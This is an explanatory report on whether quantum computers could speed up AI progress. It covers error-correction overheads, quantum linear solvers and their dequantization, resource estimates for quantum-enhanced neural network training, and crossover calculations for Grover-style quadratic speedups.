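# Quantum computing as an input to AI progress: scientific uses, evidence and timelines

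## What quantum computers do, and four ways they could help AI

A quantum computer stores information in physical systems that follow the rules of quantum mechanics, such as single ions, neutral atoms or superconducting circuits, and computes by manipulating them. Physicists proposed the idea in the early 1980s as a way to simulate molecules and materials, which ordinary computers do badly. Researchers have since found quantum algorithms for other tasks, such as breaking public-key encryption and doing some of the linear algebra used in machine learning. This has raised hopes that quantum computers could speed up AI progress. How realistic that is depends on what the machines do well, how much time and hardware their operations take, and which input to AI progress they would provide.

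### Qubits, interference and measurement

An ordinary, or classical, computer, whether a laptop or a cluster of AI chips, works on bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer works on qubits. A qubit has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Amplitudes can be negative (in general they are complex), and the squares of their magnitudes add up to 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1 at random, with these squares as the probabilities, and erases the original amplitudes. A qubit is in superposition when both amplitudes are nonzero.

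A small example uses one operation, the Hadamard gate, which turns the amplitudes (a, b) into ((a+b)/√2, (a−b)/√2). A qubit that is certainly 0 has amplitudes (1, 0). One Hadamard gate changes them to about (0.71, 0.71), and measuring the qubit at this point is like tossing a fair coin. A second Hadamard gate, applied before any measurement, returns the amplitudes to (1, 0) because the two contributions to 0 add up and the two contributions to 1 cancel. A measurement then gives 0 every time. This adding and cancelling is called interference, and it doesn't happen with coins, where the result is still random after a second toss.

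Between the two gates, the circuit can evaluate a function f, where f(0) and f(1) are each 0 or 1. It evaluates f on the superposition, flipping the sign of an input's amplitude wherever f equals 1. If f(0) and f(1) agree, both signs flip or neither does, and the final measurement still gives 0. If they differ, one sign flips, the amplitudes become (0.71, −0.71) or (−0.71, 0.71), and the second gate sends the qubit to 1. The circuit therefore determines whether the two values agree with one evaluation of f, while a classical computer needs two. The physicist David Deutsch posed this problem in 1985.

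The circuit handled both inputs but returned only one bit, which doesn't reveal f(0) itself. The same limit holds at any size. A register of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, about 10^15 for 50 qubits, but a measurement returns only n bits. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that no measurement can extract more, so a few qubits can't store a large database for later retrieval, as *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026) points out. Copying the state and measuring the copies fails too, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied, a limit that *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) lists among the basic constraints. Getting a second sample requires running the whole computation again.

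A quantum algorithm helps only when its designer can make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, and researchers know how to do that for a limited set of problems. The popular picture of a machine that tries every answer at once and prints the right one is therefore wrong.

### Logical qubits and hard operations

Physical qubits, the hardware units, often make errors. Google's *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reports that the best large machines of the time made about one error per 1,000 two-qubit operations, while many useful algorithms need fewer than one in 10 billion.

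Error correction closes the gap by spreading one logical qubit over many physical qubits. In the surface code, the most studied scheme, data qubits sit on a grid with measuring qubits between them. The measuring qubits repeatedly check whether neighbouring data qubits are consistent with each other, without revealing the data, and a classical computer uses any inconsistencies to work out where errors occurred. A grid of size d, called the code distance, uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits, and roughly d/2 errors in the wrong places can corrupt the logical qubit. When the physical error rate is below a threshold of about 1%, each increase of d by two divides the logical error rate by a roughly constant factor.

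Google's team measured that factor at 2.14. Its distance-7 logical qubit failed 0.143% of the time in each 1.1-microsecond checking cycle. Hardware has improved since, but at a factor of 2.14, reaching one error in 10 billion cycles would take a distance of about 51, or some 5,200 physical qubits per logical qubit. Better physical qubits reduce that number quickly, because the factor rises as their error rate falls.

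Error correction also slows the machine, and it slows some operations far more than others. Many logical operations are easy, but a classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit built only from those. To do what a classical computer can't efficiently simulate, a circuit also needs a hard operation, usually the T gate or the Toffoli gate. The Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, which makes it the quantum version of the AND operation in ordinary computing. The surface code cannot apply either gate directly to encoded data, so the machine prepares many noisy copies of a special state in a separate region, distils them into one good copy, and uses up that copy on a single gate. Hard operations usually take most of the resources in a calculation, so a resource estimate, the standard way to work out what an algorithm needs, counts them along with the qubits and the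 running time.

*Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a Toffoli gate takes about 5.5 × d cycles, where d is the code distance. At distance 30 and one microsecond per cycle, that is about 170 microseconds, some 500,000 times longer than a clock cycle on a 3-gigahertz processor. When the hardware that each operation ties up is also counted, the paper puts the gap at about ten orders of magnitude. Distilling in parallel can make the gate ten to a hundred times faster but requires many more qubits. A trapped-ion machine would be slower, at around 17 milliseconds per gate.

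Two other estimates of the gap are about as large or larger. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, assumed an optimistic future machine with 10,000 logical qubits and found that it would do about 10,500 low-precision multiplications a second, compared with 195 trillion on one Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, compared operations per dollar and found a slowdown of 10^13. They multiplied a factor of 1,000 for slower gates, 100 for error correction, and 100 million for the parallelism that a dollar buys on AI chips. The last factor is uncertain because it rests on the rental price of a 27-qubit machine that cannot correct errors, but even if it were a thousand times too high, the slowdown would still be 10^10.

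*Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a report from a US government workshop, considers it unlikely that quantum operations will ever be faster than classical ones. If so, any quantum advantage, meaning that a quantum computer does a stated task better than the best known classical method, has to come from needing fewer operations.

### Quadratic and exponential speedups

The reduction in operations depends on the type of speedup. A quadratic speedup reduces N steps to about √N, while an exponential speedup reduces them to roughly the logarithm of N. The table compares these speedups and multiplies each quantum count by the slowdown of 10^13 to give the equivalent number of classical steps.

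| Classical steps (N) | Quadratic speedup (√N) | Quadratic, with slowdown | Exponential speedup (log₂ N) | Exponential, with slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^3 | 10^16 | 20 | 2 × 10^14 |
| 10^12 | 10^6 | 10^19 | 40 | 4 × 10^14 |
| 10^15 | 3 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^20 | 50 | 5 × 10^14 |
| 10^20 | 10^10 | 10^23 | 66 | 7 × 10^14 |
| 10^26 | 10^13 | 10^26 | 86 | 9 × 10^14 |

With an exponential speedup, the quantum computer pulls ahead at around 5 × 10^14 steps, which one modern AI chip can do in about a second. With a quadratic speedup, this crossover point is at 10^26 steps. The table overstates the quantum advantage because it sets every other constant to one. Real algorithms with an exponential speedup usually take some power of the logarithm in steps, multiplied by factors for precision.

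Exponential speedups are also rare. Hoefler and colleagues cite a proof that quantum computers can achieve at most a fourth-power speedup on problems with no structure to exploit. The well-established exponential speedups are for problems with very particular structure: factoring large numbers, and simulating quantum systems, where a classical computer may have to track 2^n amplitudes for n particles. Even these speedups are exponential only relative to the best classical methods known today. In 2019 Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that removed an exponential speedup for recommendation systems, a kind of result known as dequantization.

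### Loading, running, reading out

The step counts above don't include loading the data into the machine or reading the answer out, and most proposals for speeding up AI run into trouble at one of those two stages.

Loading is slow because each bit of classical data needs at least one quantum operation. Hoefler and colleagues assumed that a future quantum computer would have an input rate of one gigabit per second, a ten-thousandth of the A100's. Loading a terabyte would take it more than two hours, and the A100 under a second. Many quantum algorithms also query the data repeatedly in superposition, and without special hardware they must load it again for every query. The hoped-for hardware, quantum random access memory, would look up many stored items in superposition at once. In the best-known design, a lookup activates only a few components, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that the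 device needs about as many components as it has items, and that correcting errors in all of them makes the work required grow with the size of the data again.

The running time of a quantum computation is roughly the number of operations multiplied by the time each one takes. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that useful work in chemistry and materials science requires between a billion and a trillion quantum operations. If Toffoli gates run one after another at 170 microseconds each, a billion take about two days and a trillion take more than five years.

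Reading out a large answer takes many runs. A quantum algorithm for linear equations can hold a solution with a billion entries in 30 qubits, but each run yields only 30 bits, and recovering every entry takes on the order of a billion runs or more. Greater precision also requires more runs. Estimating one output probability to within 0.001 by plain repetition takes about 250,000. The review *When AI meets quantum information* (2026) therefore warns against considering any claimed speedup separately from its assumptions about data access and readout.

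*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) gets around part of the loading problem. It proves that a small quantum computer can learn to classify data from random samples, taking them in one at a time and discarding each after use. For a problem of size N, the quantum machine needs memory that grows only as a power of log N, while any classical machine needs memory that grows almost in proportion to N. The proof assumes nothing beyond quantum mechanics. In simulations on film reviews and on gene activity in blood cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits matched classical methods that used ten thousand to a million times more memory.

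The savings were in memory, though, and the machine still has to take in about N samples, so the running time grows with the data. Sixty units times a million is only 60 million stored numbers, a few hundred megabytes, which fits in a phone's memory. The advantage would start to matter on problems too large for classical memory, but slow loading would also be the biggest drawback on those problems.

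### What makes AI systems more capable

AI progress has three inputs: computing power, better algorithms, and better data. Forecasters often group the last two as "software progress", which reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Tripling training efficiency on the same chips, for example, has the same effect as tripling the computing power. Anson Ho explains software progress in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* for treating data separately, because he thinks much of the progress credited to algorithms comes from better training data. He bases this on experience rather than measurements, though Ho finds the case persuasive.

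*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much computing power and algorithms each contributed to progress in language models. Across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, computing power accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier on a broad knowledge test. The training computation of the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared across the field contributed a factor of 7.5. The 5,000-fold figure overstates the growth because the early leader in the data is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4. The paper also omits computation used for training after the initial phase, which has since become a large part of the total. Ho's own guess for software is much higher, a tenfold gain each year, with a plausible range from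 2 to 50.

On either account, anything quantum computers contribute would add to inputs that already multiply within a year or two, so a one-off doubling in the speed of some step would be hard to see in the trend.

### The four routes

Quantum computers could add to these inputs in four ways: training or running AI models faster, hosting new kinds of model, producing simulation data for scientific AI, and enabling discoveries that improve chips, materials or energy supply.

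Training or running AI models faster would act like extra computing power and help every use of AI at once. But it faces all three obstacles at full strength, because modern AI involves enormous inputs and outputs. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes about N³ steps with the ordinary method and about N² with a quantum method, ignoring a penalty for precision. The matrices in a large language model are around 16,000 wide, so the quantum method saves a factor of perhaps 16,000, far less than the slowdown of 10^13. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that hardware trends alone will not make quantum computers matter for deep learning in the next decade or two. The exponential speedups proposed for training could overcome the slowdown, but only if the data meets certain conditions. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google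 Quantum AI and so have reason to be optimistic, know of no specific problem on which quantum linear algebra delivers an exponential speedup from end to end.

New kinds of model would count as better algorithms. The quantum computer would run a circuit with adjustable settings, which training tunes much as it tunes the weights of a neural network. Tomašev and colleagues argue that such a model should in principle be at least as good as a classical one. A large enough fault-tolerant quantum computer, one that corrects errors while it computes, could reproduce any classical network exactly, and designers could then add quantum operations and retrain. But the quantum computer would first have to run the whole classical network at its slower speed, and nobody knows whether ordinary data such as text or images contain patterns that quantum operations capture better. Researchers have proved exponential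 savings in the number of samples needed for some tasks where the data arrive as quantum states, for instance from a sensor or a physics experiment, but Gundlach and colleagues doubt that the savings carry over to language or images.

Simulation data would add to the third input, and Tomašev and colleagues expect this route to be useful first. AI models that predict the properties of molecules and materials learn mostly from approximate classical calculations, and inherit their errors. A quantum computer could supply accurate values where the approximations fail. Loading the input is hardly an obstacle, because a list of atoms and their positions describes a molecule completely. The output is also small, and may be a single number, such as an energy. Hoefler and colleagues call this "big compute" on small data, and for that reason they rank chemistry and materials science as the most promising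 uses of quantum computers.

The same simulations could lead to discoveries that improve AI's physical inputs, such as a better conductor for the wiring inside chips or a better material for power transmission. Such discoveries would make computing power cheaper or more plentiful. But simulation is an early step, and someone must still make the material, test it and fit it into a factory process. Each of those steps can fail or take years.

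Some products sold as quantum AI use none of these four routes. *How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that tensor networks, a mathematical tool from quantum physics, can cut the memory and computation AI models need by a factor of 10 to 100. The technique runs on classical computers, so its success is not evidence for or against quantum hardware.

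The two routes that pass through science can lead to two kinds of progress, more capable AI systems and more scientific results from AI. If quantum simulations help an AI model find a new drug, patients benefit and scientific output rises, but the next generation of AI systems is no better, because the drug adds no computing power, no algorithm, and no training data beyond a narrow area of biology. A new transistor material found in the same way would help improve AI once factories could use it. Simulation data fall in between. They would make AI models of molecules more accurate, which is a real gain in capability within chemistry, but there is little reason to expect them to help a language model write better code. A forecaster who counts every quantum-assisted discovery as faster AI progress will therefore overestimate the effect, probably by a lot, since most of the targets that researchers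 propose for quantum chemistry are catalysts, drugs and materials with no particular link to computing.

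## Training a neural network with a quantum linear solver

The most ambitious proposal for speeding up AI with a quantum computer is to use one to train ordinary neural networks, the field's most expensive job. *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) rewrites training as an enormous system of linear equations. It shows that, under certain conditions, a quantum computer could solve this system in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of weights. *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, November 2026) estimates the runtime of the whole procedure and finds that, even if only 100 weights are nonzero, it becomes faster than ordinary training only when a network has about 10^21 weights, a billion times as many as a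 trillion-weight model.

### Solving linear equations on a quantum computer

Solving a linear system means finding a list of numbers x that satisfies Ax = b, where A is a known matrix and b is a known list. *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) presented the quantum algorithm that most later proposals build on, called HHL after their initials.

A symmetric matrix has special directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or shrinks a list of numbers, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Splitting b along these directions and dividing each part by its eigenvalue solves the system. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 1/4, and b has amplitudes (0.71, 0.71) along the two directions. Dividing gives (0.71, 2.83), which rescales to the valid quantum state (0.24, 0.97). HHL does this for all directions at once. A routine called phase estimation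 writes each eigenvalue into a second register, a rotation controlled by that register adjusts the amplitudes, and the machine then runs phase estimation backwards to clear the register. The adjustment can only shrink amplitudes, so it sometimes fails and the algorithm has to repeat it.

HHL's running time is roughly log(N) × s² × κ² / ε for a system of N equations. The sparsity s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of A. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, ignoring signs, and it was 4 in the example. The permitted error is ε. A standard classical method takes time proportional to N, so HHL is exponentially faster if s, κ and 1/ε all stay small as N grows. Childs, Kothari and Somma later replaced the factor 1/ε with a power of log(1/ε) in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations* (2015).

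The output is a quantum state whose amplitudes are the entries of x. The theorist Scott Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, an essay that Nature Physics published in 2015 as *Read the fine print*, set out four conditions for a real speedup:

1. The machine must be able to load b quickly into a quantum state, either from a quantum memory or by computing it from a simple formula.
2. It must be able to apply A quickly, which usually means that A is sparse and that the machine can look up the nonzero entries in superposition.
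3. The condition number must stay small. If it grows as a power of N, the exponential speedup is gone.
4. The user must need only a few facts about x, such as the position of a very large entry, and not the whole list.

Researchers have tried to get around the first two conditions. *Toward speedup without quantum coherent access* (Nghiem, 2026) replaces the quantum memory with a circuit that a classical computer designs in advance. In the general case, though, the circuit needs about as many helper qubits as the matrix has nonzero entries.

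Aaronson also warned that HHL should be compared with the best classical method for the special systems it can handle, because it doesn't solve arbitrary linear systems. His example was a quantum algorithm that assigns a data point to one of two clusters. The simple way of loading the data works only if no small group of entries dominates the rest. When that holds, a classical computer can estimate the answer by random sampling, with at most a quadratic slowdown compared with the quantum algorithm.

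Quantum computers can solve some linear systems exponentially faster than classical computers, provided that any quantum algorithm gives an exponential speedup. Harrow and colleagues proved that any quantum computation, including the factoring algorithm that breaks encryption, can be rewritten as a linear system. But the systems this produces are very artificial, so the proof is only weak evidence of a speedup on the ones that come up in machine learning.

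### The recommendation algorithm and its classical rival

*Quantum Recommendation Systems* (Kerenidis and Prakash, 2016) described an algorithm that seemed to meet all the conditions. Its example was a shop with perhaps 100 million users, a million products and a matrix recording who likes what. Kerenidis and Prakash assumed that users fall into a small number of types, k, so that a matrix of low rank (one built from about k basic patterns) approximates the data well. The algorithm recommends a product in time that grows as a power of k and of the logarithm of the matrix size. It also avoids the readout problem, because the shop needs only one good suggestion, which a single measurement supplies.

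The survey *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (2018) described this as a significant speedup for a real-world application, but noted that nobody had a convincing argument that a classical computer couldn't match it. Aaronson gave that question to Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, expecting Tang to prove that no fast classical algorithm existed. According to Quanta Magazine's *Major Quantum Computing Advance Made Obsolete by Teenager*, Tang tried for months to find a proof without success and began to suspect that a fast classical algorithm did exist.

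*A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) uses the data structure that Kerenidis and Prakash designed for loading data into the quantum algorithm. The structure lets a quantum computer quickly prepare a state from any row of the matrix. It also lets a classical computer pick an entry from the row at random with probability proportional to the entry's square, as measuring that state would. Tang's algorithm uses this to pick a small sample of rows, finds the main patterns of taste in the sample, and draws a recommendation from them without reading a full row. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *What Is the True Promise of Quantum Computing?* (2025), Tang explained that the quantum algorithm had made little use of interference, so ordinary probabilities could replace the superpositions.

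Tang concluded from this that any quantum algorithm that assumes it can load data quickly should be compared with a classical algorithm that can sample the same data quickly. Other researchers have since applied her methods to more quantum algorithms. For example, *A Quantum-Inspired Dequantization Method for Diagonally Weighted Matrix Functions* (2026) applies them to a routine that selects features for machine learning.

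These results leave a polynomial gap, which was huge at first. The running time of Tang's original algorithm grew roughly as k^12, so ten types of user would mean about 10^12 steps before the other factors. Later classical algorithms were faster. For dense linear systems at a fixed condition number and accuracy, a quantum algorithm needs about ρ lookups of the data and the best classical algorithm about ρ^4, where ρ² is at most the rank of the matrix. Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* that no classical algorithm of this kind can do substantially better in the worst case. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol discovered the main result, and the researchers rewrote and checked the proof.

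A fourth-power speedup helps much more than a quadratic one. If each lookup counts as one step and quantum steps are 10^13 times slower, the quantum algorithm overtakes the classical one at ρ of about 20,000, where the classical algorithm needs 2 × 10^17 steps. A large AI cluster does that many in a fraction of a second. But in the hard cases that Chakrabarti and colleagues constructed, the matrix has about as many entries as the classical algorithm has steps, so the quantum computer would need a quantum memory holding about 10^17 numbers.

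Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues (2019) tested classical sampling algorithms in *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice* and found that they work well only on very large matrices with low rank and a low condition number. Practical datasets are often sparse and high-rank, the kind of input HHL handles. A proposal for training neural networks therefore has the best chance of a lasting exponential speedup if its equations are sparse.

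### From gradient descent to linear equations

Liu and colleagues aimed for exactly that. Their procedure starts from gradient descent, the standard training method. At each step a computer works out the gradient, meaning how the network's error (its loss) changes as each weight changes, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η × gradient at θ(t)

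Here θ is the list of weights and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. This step is hard to perform on a quantum computer because quantum operations are linear, while the gradient of a neural network is a complicated nonlinear function of the weights.

**Writing the update as a polynomial.** Close to a reference point, a polynomial can approximate the gradient. If u is the list of weights measured from that point, the update becomes

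u(t+1) − u(t) = F₀ + F₁u + F₂(u⊗u) + …

where u⊗u lists all the products of two weights. F₀ is the gradient at the reference point times −η. F₁ is −η times the Hessian, the matrix that records how the loss curves. This step assumes that someone can write down the coefficients explicitly, which Liu and colleagues concede may not hold for complicated networks.

The next step, Carleman linearization, treats each product of weights as a new unknown. For example, a network with one weight u might have the update u(t+1) = 0.5u + 0.1u². If y₁ = u and y₂ = u², then y₁(t+1) = 0.5y₁ + 0.1y₂, which is linear. The exact update for y₂ is 0.25y₂ plus terms in u³ and u⁴, which would need their own unknowns, and so on without end. Carleman linearization therefore drops terms above some order K. With K = 2, the update for y₂ becomes y₂(t+1) = 0.25y₂.

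How much the error from the cut matters depends on the dynamics. Starting from u = 1, the true weight after four steps is 0.093 and the linear version gives 0.086. The error peaks at about 0.011 and then shrinks. If the update is u(t+1) = 1.5u + 0.1u² instead, the true value after four steps is 9.2 and the linear version gives 7.8. The error grows from 0.03 to 1.4 in the last two of those steps. Dynamics of the first kind, in which disturbances die away, are called dissipative. For a neural network this roughly means that the loss curves upwards in every direction, as at the bottom of a bowl, and that the learning rate is small.

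The procedure then writes all the training steps as one linear system, with a block of equations for each step. For a million weights and K = 3, each block has about 10^18 unknowns, so 100 steps give 10^20 in total. A 67-qubit state has enough amplitudes to hold them all. The procedure needs dissipation here too, because it keeps the condition number of the combined system below 2(T+1), or 202 for T = 100 steps.

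A variant of HHL solves the system, provided each row has few nonzero entries. This requires a heavily pruned network, in which each weight's update depends on only a few others. The starting weights must also be mostly zero, so that the machine can load them without a quantum memory. Repeated measurements of the final state identify the nonzero weights, and further runs estimate their values. This readout is practical only if the number of nonzero weights, r, stays fixed as the network grows.

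If these conditions hold, the running time for n weights is proportional to T times a power of log n. If the system is only mostly dissipative, the factor of T becomes T².

Liu and colleagues used classical computers to test the dissipation condition on an image classifier with 7 million weights. They trained it conventionally, kept the largest 10% of the weights, and tracked the curvature of the loss as training continued. Their estimate of the linearization error fell at first and then grew exponentially. They therefore proposed reading out the weights and reloading them every 100 steps, which resets the error but loses some accuracy each time. For a network of 103 million weights, it was practical to examine the curvature only immediately after pruning, when it looked similar.

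The experiment supports the idea that training is dissipative for a while at the start. It also shows a conflict between the assumptions. Ten percent of 7 million weights is 700,000 nonzero weights, but the theory needs r to stay constant as networks grow.

Liu and colleagues also argue that nobody is likely to dequantize the method. A fast classical algorithm for every dissipative system of this type would let classical computers efficiently do anything that quantum computers can, which few researchers believe possible. But the argument applies to the hardest of these systems, and nobody has shown that training real networks is among them. Gundlach and colleagues are highly skeptical of such proposals because the conditions are so complicated.

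### What the whole procedure costs

Wolf and colleagues took the assumptions as given, including full dissipation, and calculated running times for 100 training steps on batches of 2,048 images. They assumed that each T gate, the hard operation in their count, takes 10 nanoseconds and that a classical computer performs 10^9 operations per second. The table gives their results for r = 100 at three levels of completeness.

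| What the quantum side includes | Classical baseline | Crossover (weights) | Time at crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The linear solver alone | Classical solver for the same linear system | 10^3 | 10^9 seconds |
| Solver, loading and readout | Classical solver for the same linear system | 10^6 | 10^19 seconds |
| Full procedure, including the gradient | Ordinary gradient descent | 10^21 | over 10^20 seconds |

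The first two results overstate the quantum computer's advantage because they compare it with a classical solver that must handle the roughly n³ extra unknowns introduced by Carleman linearization. Ordinary training, the method people actually use, handles only n weights. Most of the increase from 10^6 to 10^21 comes from switching to ordinary training as the classical comparison.

The final figure can be checked with simple arithmetic. With r = 100, a single run of the quantum solver needs about 2 × 10^18 T gates, which take 1.8 × 10^10 seconds, or nearly 600 years. Reading out 100 weights to 1% accuracy takes r³/ε² = 10^10 runs, for a total of 1.8 × 10^20 seconds. The classical reference network needs 296 operations per weight to process one image, and training takes three times as many because it also computes the gradient. Multiplying by 2,048 images and 100 steps gives 1.8 × 10^8 operations,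 or 0.18 seconds, per weight. Dividing 1.8 × 10^20 by 0.18 gives 10^21 weights.

A machine doing 10^9 operations per second is about 200,000 times slower than one AI chip from 2020. A cluster of 100,000 modern chips, each doing 10^15 operations per second, would be 10^11 times faster than that machine and would move the crossover to about 10^32 weights. For a trillion-weight network, the cluster would finish the 100 steps in about two seconds at full speed. The quantum procedure would take about 10^20 seconds, hundreds of times the age of the universe.

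Even beyond the crossover, the quantum advantage is limited because the linear system contains F₀, the gradient at the starting point. F₀ has one entry per weight, and a classical computer has to calculate it from the training data. This takes 1.8 million operations per weight, a hundredth of what 100 steps of normal training take. Both methods therefore take time proportional to n, so there is no exponential speedup. However large the network, the quantum procedure can be at most about 100 times faster, since it replaces 100 gradients with one. Running more steps between restarts would raise this limit, but the linearization error eventually grows exponentially, so Liu and colleagues restart every 100 steps, and each restart needs a new gradient.

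Results also get much worse when more weights survive. The readout takes r³ runs and each run takes time proportional to r², so the quantum time grows as r⁵. To keep an advantage in readout, r must grow more slowly than the fifth root of n, which is only about 250 for a trillion weights. When Wolf and colleagues kept 10% of the weights, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, they found no crossover once readout was included.

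### What could move the crossover

Several choices in the estimate are unfavourable to quantum computers, and the choice of solver matters most. Wolf and colleagues used an older one because it is the only quantum linear solver with a published estimate detailed down to the level of error correction. Its running time grows as κ²/ε², while that of the solver Liu and colleagues had in mind grows as κ times a power of log(1/ε). With κ = 202 and ε = 0.01, the newer solver is up to 2 million times faster. For the trillion-weight network, this would at best reduce the time from 10^20 seconds, or about 3 trillion years, to about 2 million years.

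Better readout could also help. In the best case, reading n values takes a number of runs proportional to n/ε². For 100 weights, that would be a million runs instead of 10 billion, which cuts the time to about 180 years. The runs are independent, so a million quantum computers could finish them in about an hour and a half. The AI cluster would still train all trillion weights, rather than 100, in two seconds.

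Other choices make the estimate too low. A T gate of 10 nanoseconds is about a hundred times shorter than one error-checking cycle on Google's 2024 chip. At the 170 microseconds that Babbush and colleagues estimated for a Toffoli gate, the hour and a half would become three years. Wolf and colleagues also left out the preparation of the special states that T gates use up, and the runs that must be discarded because the measurement returns the wrong training step.

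Ordinary dense training may also be too weak a baseline when only 100 weights end up nonzero. If those weights are known in advance, a classical computer can train them alone, which takes 18 seconds on the slow machine with the same amount of computation per weight. Unlike training a fixed pruned network, the quantum method could in principle change which weights are nonzero, but nobody has shown that this helps in practice.

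Gundlach and colleagues describe an alternative, proposed in 2021, that avoids reading out weights. It applies to very wide networks, whose training can be approximated by a linear system with one equation per training example. The quantum computer solves that system and returns the trained network's prediction for a given input. The proposal's conditions held on MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits, but Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether they hold more generally. The method also needs quantum memory, and it never produces a trained network that a classical computer could run.

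The gradient is the harder obstacle because faster gates and better solvers would not remove it. Wolf and colleagues see a way around it only where the update rule has a compact description, so that the quantum computer can generate the coefficients itself. In many physics equations, for example, each variable interacts with a few neighbours according to a fixed formula. The gradient of a language model depends on its training text, and nobody knows a short formula for that.

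## Quadratic speedups for search and optimization

The training proposal would give an exponential speedup under conditions that real networks don't meet. Grover's search applies to far more problems because it needs only a way to check whether a candidate answer is right, but it takes about √N checks instead of N, which is only a quadratic speedup. Researchers have built on it to propose faster search, sampling, optimization and testing of neural networks. However, classical computers can do their checks in parallel, while the quantum steps have to run one after another.

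### How Grover's search works

Lov Grover published the algorithm in 1996. The machine starts with all N candidates in superposition, each with amplitude 1/√N, and then repeats two steps. First, it runs the check on the superposition and flips the sign of the right candidate's amplitude. Then it reflects every amplitude about the average, so that an amplitude a becomes 2 × average − a.

With four candidates, every amplitude starts at 0.5. The check changes the right one to −0.5, which lowers the average to 0.25. Reflecting each amplitude about that average takes the three wrong ones to 0 and the right one to 1, so one round is enough. With a million candidates, the amplitudes start at 0.001, and each early round adds about 0.002 to the right one. Its amplitude gets close to 1 after about 785 rounds, while a classical computer needs 500,000 checks on average. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and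 Vazirani had already proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if checking candidates is the only way to learn about the problem.

Each round of Grover's algorithm works on the amplitudes left by the previous round, so the rounds can't run side by side. Measuring after a tenth of the rounds gives the right answer only about 2.4% of the time. Splitting a search among a hundred classical processors makes it a hundred times faster, but splitting it among a hundred quantum computers makes it only ten times faster, because each machine still needs a tenth of the rounds to search its share of the candidates.

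One proposed use of Grover's search in AI is choosing the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate. Gundlach and colleagues list three conditions for this to work. First, blind search through N² candidates has to beat a smarter classical method that tries only N. Second, the same settings must give the same loss every time, because Grover's search easily fails when the check makes random errors. Third, without quantum memory, a small sample has to stand in for the training data to keep loading manageable. Even then, they estimate that the search would need about 10^24 candidates to show an advantage, while the largest search over training settings they know of in deep learning ran several hundred experiments. For choosing among possible actions in reinforcement learning, the threshold is above 10^20 candidates.

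### The crossover formula

Suppose the quantum computer needs M steps of length t_q, where the classical computer needs M² trials of length t_c. If the trials are independent, P processors can share them equally:

quantum time = M × t_q

classical time = M² × t_c / P

The quantum computer is faster when M is larger than P × t_q / t_c. Multiplying by t_q gives the shortest run in which it can win:

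crossover time = P × t_q² / t_c

The table shows this for a classical trial of 1 nanosecond and two lengths of quantum step.

| Classical processors (P) | Crossover, 1-millisecond step | Crossover, 10-microsecond step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 100 seconds |
| 1 million | 32 years | 28 hours |
| 1 billion | 32,000 years | 3 years |

The crossover time is proportional to the square of the quantum step time, so making each step 100 times faster shortens it by a factor of 10,000. Running K quantum computers in parallel divides it only by K, so the crossover time depends on the number of classical processors per quantum computer.

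A million processors is a modest amount of hardware by AI standards. If a trial takes a thousand multiplications, 5,000 A100 chips can do as many trials per second as a million of these processors. The 1-millisecond quantum step is very fast for such a trial, because a single multiplication of two 10-bit numbers takes 200 hard operations in a row, or 2 milliseconds, on the optimistic future machine that Hoefler and colleagues assumed.

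The formula also shows which problems are too small to benefit. Randomized smoothing, a method for checking a neural network's behaviour, adds random noise to an input many times and counts how often the network gives the same answer. Wolf and colleagues cite a quantum version with a quadratic speedup. Measuring the frequency to within 0.001 takes on the order of a million classical runs, so the quantum version needs about a thousand steps. With M at about 1,000, the quantum computer is faster than even one classical processor only if each quantum step takes less than a thousand times as long as a classical run.

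### The estimates from 2020 and 2023

Babbush and colleagues introduced a version of this formula in a 2020 paper. Their first example was a check that needs only 100 hard operations. It would take 17 milliseconds on their assumed quantum machine, and they assumed a classical core would need 33 nanoseconds. The crossover came at 2.4 hours against one core, 100 days if parallel hardware makes the classical method a thousand times faster, and 280 years if the classical method is a million times faster.

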